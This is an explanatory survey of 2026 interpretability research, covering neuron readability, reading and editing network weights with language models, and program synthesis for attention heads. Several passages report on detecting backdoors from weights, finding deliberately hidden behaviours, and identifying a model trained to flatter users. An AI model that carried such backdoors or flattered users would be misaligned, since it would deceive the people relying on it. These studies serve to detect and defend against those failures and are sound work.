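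That experiment suggests that the original mess came from the design, not from a shortage of neurons. But it concerns image networks and relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image network, where neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Both results could be right, because AlexNet also lacks the later improvements.

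There is also a theoretical case for expecting clean neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a transformer probably compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but not in its neurons. Overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more space than the overlap saved. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can overlap features, but not which parts of a large transformer do so.

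Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look mixed result from recursive generalization, a process in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to ones it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The training history shows how each pattern led to the next, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

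The weakness of this account is that people can find some connection between almost any two things. For example, cats and cars looked unrelated for years until someone noticed the V shape they share. A fair test would measure how often people or AI judges also find a connection between responses that a computer has combined at random.

### What the 90% counts

The essay's most widely shared figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%.

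A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. The relu neurons described earlier are never negative, but most recent language models use a more elaborate kind. It takes two weighted sums of the stream h, with weights g and u:

```
activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)       where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(-z))
output     = activation × w          added to the residual stream
```

SiLU works much like relu. It turns 4 into 3.93 and −4 into −0.07, so the first sum acts as a gate that lets the second through or almost blocks it. If the first sum is 4, the activation is 11.8 when the second sum is 3 and −11.8 when it is −3. If the first sum is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size for either of those second sums. The neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. Cammarata judges each sign, or pole, separately, so a neuron that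 does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. One neuron is most active on text about the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other sea voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata advises against treating any of these percentages as precise, and added one mainly because early readers wanted a rough number.

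The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't represent three years of progress. The 1.7% is the share of an older model's neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict token by token from a short phrase. The 90% is the share of a newer model's poles that seem to have one main job. A neuron could easily have one job and still fail the older test if the job is hard to put in a phrase or if the neuron's strength varies in ways the phrase doesn't capture. The two figures also come from different explainers, so they don't show how much the neurons themselves have improved.

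### Goodfire's three measurements

A month after the essay, Cammarata and four colleagues published more careful measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. One shared expert processes every token.

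Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 (7.8%) with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the token that comes next. If the loss starts at 2.0, for example, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, and the probability of the right token typically falls by about 6%.

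Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, which is reasonable for an average over a lot of text, but a few abilities could be damaged more. The result also doesn't mean the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the strongest 320 are different at each token.

They next measured how many jobs each neuron has. Earlier work had mostly judged this by whether the texts that activate a neuron share a theme. Tigges and colleagues instead traced, for individual activations, which earlier parts of the network had driven the neuron and which later parts had used its output. They call this pattern a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes, so two very different texts count as one mode if the neuron has the same causes and effects in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for instance, mainly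 concerns Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Judging neurons by their connections comes closer to describing an algorithm than judging them by texts, because it records what leads to what. It also changes the definition of "readable", which accounts for part of the improvement since 2023.

For the last measurement, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Other models then tried to use these descriptions in three ways:

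- They predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They predicted the neuron's strength at each token where it was highly active. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and put these predictions in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- They wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

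The 95% is the weakest evidence of the three. If a neuron responded only to Colorado, the description "US states" would still easily separate passages about Colorado from random text. Only passages about other states, such as Utah, would show that the description was too broad, which was already a problem with GPT-4's descriptions.

The 73% figure is more impressive than the 2023 result because the numbers produced from a description have to be usable by the rest of the model, whereas in the 2023 study they only had to correlate with the real activations. But the figure is for replacing one neuron at a time while all the others work normally. A readable program would have to replace all the neurons together, and a small error in each could build up from layer to layer.

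All of these results also depend on the texts used, as did human annotators' descriptions of BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that large models are readable. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). But Goodfire's earlier project for Rakuten used autoencoder features, which the new work presents as unnecessary.

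### Reading what a neuron writes

GPT-4's descriptions covered what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does, which an algorithm also needs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these effects in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme.

A neuron multiplies its activation by w, a list of numbers fixed during training, and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation therefore determines only how much of w is added and with which sign. To find out what w means, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts,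 giving one table per layer that converts any direction in the stream into the words that direction makes the model more likely to produce.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 that is active on prompts about a password-cracking tool and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. By its inputs, this is a textbook polysemantic neuron. But the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and on both prompts the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Put together, the two halves look a little like code:

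```
if the text is about John the Ripper or the fourth Gospel:
    make "John" more likely
```

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That would help anyone writing a program from the labels, because a label that is right in one layer wouldn't have to be translated again for the next.

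Facts were less tidy, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. Most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could understand their contributions one by one. But no single line of the program contains the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. Many neurons each make the answer somewhat more likely, and the answer comes from their total, which is closer to a large vote than to a sequence of steps. Shone and Dunlap describe such facts as distributed but still readable.

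The J-lens shows concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues describe these as a small part of the model's processing, most of which is automatic. A neuron that tracks something with no name could therefore look meaningless or misleadingly simple through the lens. The lens also relies on an average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text are noisy enough to corrupt it. They offer an improved version that mostly discards those positions.

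*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by a similar result with autoencoder features, but unlike those features, neurons need no extra training. Neurons did better at changing behaviour, where adding their outputs to the stream worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models.

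### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a version of the same test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire fixed the number of neurons and measured the rise in loss, while inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token.

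In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
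|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Labelling every neuron would not be enough to explain a network's predictions. If every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect ten-word label, a list of the labels that matter for predicting one token would be nearly three million words long, and it still would not describe how the neurons affect one another.

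These counts are probably higher than necessary, because the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and some of those may have little effect on the output. Choosing neurons by their effect could give a shorter list. The growth in the counts with model size ranges from 1.4-fold to 20-fold across families, and the families cover different ranges of size, so these figures don't support a precise forecast for much larger models.

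The study also makes Goodfire's 7.8% figure look less striking. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. With all the active neurons ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router has already sorted to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So far, inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. To test Cammarata's 90% figure directly, inneratom-ai also plans to label neurons. Counting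 neurons can't test that figure, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each could still have a single clear function.

### Responses to the essay

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of enthusiasm, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. MIT Technology Review also gathered objections for its 19 October 2026 article, which *Media Monitor* summarises.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 paper that found high error rates in GPT-4's descriptions, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. The November papers have since reported experiments that others can repeat, which partly addresses his first criticism. They do less to address the second, because even if each neuron has a clear function, researchers still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

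Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles with one main function, whereas ARC wants explanations that predict a network's performance. Good descriptions of several neurons haven't achieved that even for ARC's 432-parameter network.

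Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Some of the evidence for readable neurons predated October, which is one reason to agree. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From labels to steps

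*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared before the essay, provides the best evidence that neurons can give more than labels. The researchers traced circuits through a model's own neurons, without a transcoder, and found that these circuits were as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

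A hundred neurons is few enough to read, and this doesn't conflict with the 286,000. Arora and colleagues studied what decides between two forms of a verb while the rest of the model ran as usual. The 23-model study covered what a model needs to predict any token of ordinary text nearly as well as before. Researchers can therefore hope for short explanations of particular choices, even if a full account of one token would be very long.

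Arora and colleagues also studied questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. The circuit supports a two-line program:

```
state  = state_of(city)
answer = capital_of(state)
```

This is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, with named variables and ordered steps, and the intervention is evidence that the model uses the intermediate value. The program doesn't specify how `state_of` works. If `state_of` resembles the facts that Shone and Dunlap traced, many neurons each contribute to its output, and writing it out would mean listing them.

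Neuron labels also don't describe attention, which has to move the city's name from where it appears to where the model gives its answer. A program written only from neuron labels would therefore omit that step.

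## AI models that read another network's weights

Neuron labels come from watching a network run, so they depend on which texts it is run on. Reading the weights avoids this problem, because the weights and the network's layout together determine what it does on every possible input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asked why researchers don't train one model to turn another's weights into an interpretation. Most earlier attempts aimed only to predict facts about a network, such as its test score or the settings used to train it. Researchers trying to get closer to a readable algorithm have trained models specially for the job and, since late 2026, pasted weights into the prompt of a general-purpose model.

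### A decompiler trained on compiled programs

To learn to translate weights into code, a model needs many thousands of networks paired with the programs they run. Few such pairs existed, because people had worked out very few networks by hand. In an early project, online by 2024, one researcher created pairs by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights with Tracr. A decompiler learns from these pairs to recover the program from the weights.

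A generator wrote the programs at random. It started with a pool of variables, then repeatedly applied random functions to some of them and replaced those variables with the results until only one was left. Tracr couldn't compile most of these programs, or took too long to, so the researcher discarded them, and worried that the remaining programs covered too little of what RASP can express.

The decompiler was a transformer of the kind used to translate between human languages. To feed in the weights, the researcher flattened each table of weights into a list of numbers, padded the lists to the same length, and labeled each with its table's type, layer and head. The transformer then processed each table as it would a word in a sentence to be translated. Its output was a program with four tokens per line, one for the function and three for its inputs, with a blank for any input the function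 didn't need.

After training on about 550,000 pairs, the decompiler reproduced 26% of the original programs word for word. But 91% of its programs compiled, and 73% did the same thing as the original. The last figure is higher than the first because the same program can be written in many ways. For example, two variables that don't depend on each other can come in either order.

Matching the original program's wording was a poor goal for the same reason. In a second test, the decompiler predicted each token from the original program up to that point, instead of from its own output. Exact matches rose to 31%, but only about 42% of the programs worked. When the decompiler would have defined the two variables in the other order, it could no longer keep track of which one it had already written.

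If the decompiler gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole program of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. The researcher calculated that getting 73% of programs entirely right corresponds to getting 98.9% of tokens right, which implies programs of about 28 tokens, or seven lines. At the same rate, a 100-line program would be entirely right only about 1% of the time. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the decompiler reads its own output as it writes. Mistakes are easy to catch, since anyone can run the program and the network on the same inputs and compare the results.

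The researcher named three obstacles to using the method on real models:

- Tracr's weights are unnaturally clean. Most are zero, the rest form visible lines and triangles, and there is no superposition. Trained weights look almost random, so there is little reason to expect this decompiler to work on them.
- The decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. At that ratio, decompiling a model with 100 billion weights would take one with 100 trillion.
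- RASP code is still hard to read. The researcher compared the result to recovering assembly code (the low-level language closest to machine instructions) from a binary, which helps with a short program but much less with a billion lines.

Huang and colleagues' method avoids the first two problems for small transformers because it works on trained weights and needs no learned decompiler, but its programs can still be hard to read.

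### Teaching a language model to read weights

A language model can also learn to read weights and answer questions about them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) first tested whether such a model can follow a network's computation. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights and an input. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights and sorted four-token inputs into ten classes. Every training step used a new transformer, so memorising them did not help.

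The reader model learned to multiply a table of weights by a list of activations. Its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for some 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. When Kabra and colleagues then gave it a whole MLP block to compute at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. Because an MLP block only adds to the residual stream, a classifier given only the incoming stream, without the MLP weights, scored 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut and never learned to use the weights.

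Kabra and colleagues reached 99% on new networks by splitting up the task. The language model did each of five multiplications separately, and ordinary code did everything in between. They acknowledge that ordinary code could do the multiplications too, so the result has no practical use in itself. It does show that a language model can take in weights accurately but struggles to chain the steps together, as following an algorithm requires.

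They then dropped simulation and trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" They wanted to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The networks the reader was trained on had various harmless defects but no backdoors. On 100 new networks, half of them with the simplest kind of backdoor, the reader scored 0.93, meaning it would rate a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time. The score fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. A hand-designed statistic did slightly better than the reader on the simplest kind but was no better than chance on two others, where the reader still scored 0.74 and 0.77.

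The reader built by Kabra and colleagues is useful for screening, though at a setting that caught 94% of the simplest backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. It is far from explaining a network, because they say it detects statistical signs of a backdoor and not the mechanism behind it. A reader that had first learned to simulate networks did worse on the mixture, scoring 0.73, so the better reader doesn't seem to rely on working through the computation.

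A related method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a model to describe in English how further training has changed its own weights. This is easier in one respect, because the model has an earlier version for comparison.

### Weights pasted into a prompt

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read a network's weights with no special training. They printed the weights as rows of numbers and asked Astra in plain language what the network did. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, and called all of this weight-space programming.

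In the best-known test, the networks had learned to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra named all four games without running code or having a list to choose from. For the Breakout network, it read 17,253 weights and was 99% confident in its answer. It also identified the shapes that three image generators draw and the languages that three text models were trained on.

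Critics soon pointed out that the game test was easier than it sounds. Each network receives the game as a grid, and the prompt labelled the inputs as "agent", "moving objects" and so on. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to plot how strongly the first layer responds to each square. The plots show the Breakout paddle as a row along the bottom and something like the Pac-Man maze, so a person could recognise most of the games at a glance. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that a much smaller model could also read the game networks.

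Astra didn't have the plot, but it may not need one. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it a picture's raw colour values as a list of numbers, without the width or height. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. If it can recognise a picture from a list of pixel values, it can probably recognise a game board from a list of first-layer weights. This is a real ability, but it works on networks whose inputs are laid out like a picture, and it doesn't require following the computation past the first layer.

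Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the post mixes two activities. In some experiments, including the game test, Astra read the weights directly. In others, it wrote Python programs to analyse or edit them. Using code is a good way to study a network, but it is closer to ordinary interpretability research than to reading. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming: What Is Measured and What Is Anecdote*, noted that some of the results rest on only three or four correct answers, but praised the team for releasing complete logs.

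### The replication with Claude

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and usually made several attempts per network. The main results for reading were:

| Network | Question | Correct | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player | Which game? | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
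| Player of a simple control task | Which task? | 13 of 40 | A task with the same number of inputs and outputs |
| Image generator | Which shape? | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| Text model | Which language? | 5 of 15 | English |
| Text model | Which head copies? | 15 of 15 | – |
| Two versions of a chat model | Which one flatters the user? | 6 of 6 | – |

The Atari networks were a harder test than the original game networks because they read the 128 bytes of the console's memory rather than a grid. Those bytes have no labels or spatial layout. Claude named Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout in four of five attempts, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

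The AI model found which bytes had unusually large weights, and Kundu confirmed that it had picked the right ones. It then matched those bytes to memory maps of Atari games published online, recalling, for example, that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes just as well but recalled no map that fit them. Kundu rightly treats finding the bytes as reading the weights and naming them as recall.

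The text models show the same division more sharply. Kundu trained one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese written in Roman letters, then removed the parts that connect the network to actual characters, leaving about 7.1 million weights. Claude could calculate with these weights in Python but wasn't allowed to run the network. It had to name the language and find the induction heads, which look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared and copy it.

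To check the second answer, Kundu ran the complete models on random text repeated twice and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence. Each model had one head that clearly did this, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. On the Python and English models, Claude usually named some weaker heads as well, but every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. Although nothing in the prompt suggested it, Claude used an analysis that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplying each head's weight tables together to see where the head attends and what it copies.

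All 15 of Claude's answers for the language were "English". For the Python model, Claude had evidence against this. It estimated from the weights that the model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two, which fits code full of brackets and symbols. Claude explained the difference away, and it never considered romanised Japanese, though its confidence was only 0.3 to 0.4. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra answered six out of six correctly on a similar test, so this failure may be specific to Claude.

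Prior knowledge can also interfere with reading a network's structure. Induction heads rely on other heads that record the preceding token. Claude assumed that these preceding-token heads had to be in the first layer, so it never found the strongest one in the Python model, which is in the third.

Claude did better than Astra at telling which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small chat model from Google, had learned to flatter users by repeating their suggested answers. Astra had failed all four times from the weights alone. Claude was right in all six runs because it found attention heads in late layers that copied answer labels such as "A" or "B" much more strongly in one version. But there were only three pairs of models, and Claude also had the table linking tokens to the residual stream, which Astra may not have had.

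### Recognising structure and guessing the rest

A correct answer is evidence that Claude read the weights only if a guess would probably have been wrong. Kundu therefore included ten untrained networks, whose weights were still at their random starting values, and Claude recognised all ten. So Claude doesn't just name a famous game or data set whatever weights it sees. But it often recognised the untrained networks from the exact range that a standard software library uses for starting values, so its success here also depended partly on knowing how people usually build networks.

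Kundu's other control reordered the hidden neurons. If the neurons and all their connections move together, the network computes the same function, so a faithful reading shouldn't change. Claude named the right Atari game in six of eight attempts on the reordered networks, about the same as before. But this control tests very little, and Kundu calls it "close to trivial". Claude mostly looks at how large the weights from each input are, and reordering the neurons leaves each input with the same set of weights in a different order.

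An accident in the experiments on simple control tasks was more informative. Kundu padded every network to eight inputs and four outputs so that the number of inputs and outputs wouldn't give away the task. A well-known task called LunarLander has the same shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five outputs, but that shape matched another published task, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. In this second version, Claude was right all seven times that it noticed some inputs were unused and wrong all 21 times that it didn't. In one of the correct answers, Claude reasoned that an unused input never affects the network's error, so training should leave its weights in their original geometric arrangement. It counted six inputs whose weights had moved and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs.

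Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a better-designed version of this test. The networks classify small images and have about 125,000 weights each, which Claude Opus 5.5 had to read without any tools. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes. Claude identified the data set with 90% confidence from the last layer, which separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In the usual class order, those four are the vehicles and the others are animals.

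Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split at its new positions, so it was reading the numbers. But it still said the classes were in the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. The order would not have affected a reader that followed the weights from the image to the output.

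The same thing happened with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4. That output stands for trees, but Claude labelled it "frog" after misidentifying the training data as CIFAR-10 animals.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain everything in these experiments. Given a network of the same shape trained on Japanese characters, Claude said that the images were greyscale strokes, although the prompt described them as colour. It also did local arithmetic well. In networks stopped after three training steps, it noticed that some running averages were near 0.729. These averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, and 0.9³ is 0.729, so Claude inferred that training had lasted about three steps. Ahmed concludes that Claude combines such arithmetic with memories of famous data sets,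 and finds no sign that it traces the computation through the middle layers. This fits the evidence, though most conditions had only one run, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

In terms of Olah's `y = x + 5`, Claude can often recover part of the equation from the weights, but it takes the meanings of x and y from memory. The equation is the easiest part for people to check, while a wrong name for x or y, such as "frog", sounds as plausible as a right one.

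Both studies used Claude Opus 5.5, and the failures they report may be out of date. Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, quotes a later walkthrough of weight-space programming in which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 "performed much better than Opus 5.5".

### Repair and writing as tests of understanding

Someone who understands a broken network should be able to fix it. In one of Kundu's tests, a network controlled a car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, but the network pushed right at every step, so the car never reached the top. Given the weights, the game's code and one failed attempt, Claude correctly diagnosed the fault, and all five of its edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%.

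The edits didn't repair what the network had learned, however. Each one turned a spare neuron into a detector of the car's direction and used it to install a textbook rule:

```
push in the direction the car is already moving
```

Claude made ten edits, five for this game and five for another. In nine of them it disconnected the trained neurons, and in the other it overrode them. The edits required Claude to understand the game and how to write a rule as weights, but required little understanding of the old network.

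Writing a network's weights from scratch tests the same skill. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the weights of small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, with no training. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on new examples. One network, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B by repeatedly replacing the pair with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). The pair (12, 8) becomes (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and finally (4, 0), so the answer is 4. The network does this with three relu neurons, repeated 1,000 times.

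Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the networks were understandable. One session of Claude described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. For the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks were all 100% accurate and averaged 1.74 times the original size. Networks built without the description averaged about 2,000 times the original size, so the description conveyed how the network worked, not just what it did. This would be a demanding test for explanations of trained networks too. These networks were easy to describe because an agent had written them from known algorithms, so they are unusually clean, like Tracr's.

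The claim that drew the most attention came from Takehi and colleagues, who asked Astra to make a working language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a set of 500 problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model's main problem was repeating itself until it ran out of space, which happened on 93% of answers. Astra found a direction in the activations associated with this repetition and edited two layers to counteract it.

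Besides reading the weights, Astra wrote code and could try out edited versions of the model on practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, note that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible issue. They show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used a standard optimisation method to choose the changes in a few minutes, and needed to change only an eighth as many weights.

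Claude did even better in Kundu's replication, raising the score from 6.7% to 58.1%, but its edit acted at the model's output. One part of the edit multiplied the scores for all possible next tokens by 0.68. This has the same effect as strengthening the penalty on words already used and raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.6 to 0.88. More randomness makes the model less likely to repeat itself exactly. The other part made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely.

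Kundu tested the temperature change separately and found that it accounted for 14 of the 51 points gained in mathematics and 30 of the 32 gained on a test of following instructions. A user could have gotten nearly all of the gain in following instructions by changing the model's temperature setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped.

Astra and Claude fixed the same fault with edits in different places. Claude considered removing an internal direction, as Astra did, but decided against it because the direction it could measure mixed looping with ordinary reasoning. Both edits worked, so fixing a fault is weak evidence of having found the mechanism that caused it.

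## Attention heads replaced by Python programs written by an AI

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had an explainer model write a Python program for one attention head at a time, a much smaller job than reading a whole network's weights at once. They then replaced the heads' calculations in the target model with these programs and checked how well the model still worked.

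For each token in a text, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. The shares for a whole text form a table called an attention matrix. Each row lists the shares for one token, with a column for each token that can receive attention. The programs reproduce only this part of what the head computes.

### From attention patterns to code

The explainer was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from Anthropic. For each head, the procedure has five steps:

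1. Record the head's attention matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
3. Ask Claude for Python functions that take only the text and return an attention matrix. The functions can use standard language software, such as a grammar parser.
4. Run the functions and measure how far their matrices are from the real ones. The measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero for identical shares and largest when they don't overlap at all.
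5. Show Claude where the best function did well and badly, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new texts.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier page from the same project, give some short programs of this kind. The version below adapts one of them to models that can't look ahead, such as GPT-2:

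```
def punctuation_head(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    out = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        marks = [j for j in range(1, i + 1) if tokens[j] in ".,!?"]
        if marks:
            out[i, marks] = 1 / len(marks)   # share attention among punctuation so far
        else:
            out[i, 0] = 1                    # otherwise look at the first token
    return out
```

In "Tom fell , then cried", the first two tokens attend to "Tom" and the other three attend to the comma. A program like this can be wrong, but its mistakes are easy to find. For one head in the language model BERT, for example, the program's attention matrix has a diagonal stripe that the real head's matrix doesn't have, which is obvious when the two are side by side.

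Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and kept one for each of the 1,664 heads in four models. The library of programs cost about $150, or 9 cents per head.

### The overlap score

To judge the finished programs, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union. They compare the real matrix A with the program's matrix Â entry by entry, add up the smaller number of each pair, and divide by the sum of the larger numbers:

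overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the program always looks at the first one:

```
real head            program
1.0                  1
0.8  0.2             1  0
0.7  0.2  0.1        1  0  0
```

The smaller numbers add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5. The larger ones add up to 1 + (1 + 0.2) + (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 3.5. The overlap is 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

Because every row adds up to 1, the score depends only on the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. If that share is s, the overlap is s/(2 − s). This makes the published averages easier to interpret:

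| Model | Heads | Average overlap | Attention in the right place at that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

The programs fit BERT much less well. Hayes and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens, which allows more complicated patterns.

The averages are far above those of three baselines, which attend to a random token in each row, attend to the same random token in every row, or spread attention evenly. The baselines don't include the most obvious competitor, a program that always attends to the first token. In the small example, that program scored 71%, above GPT-2's average.

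### Running the model with programs inside

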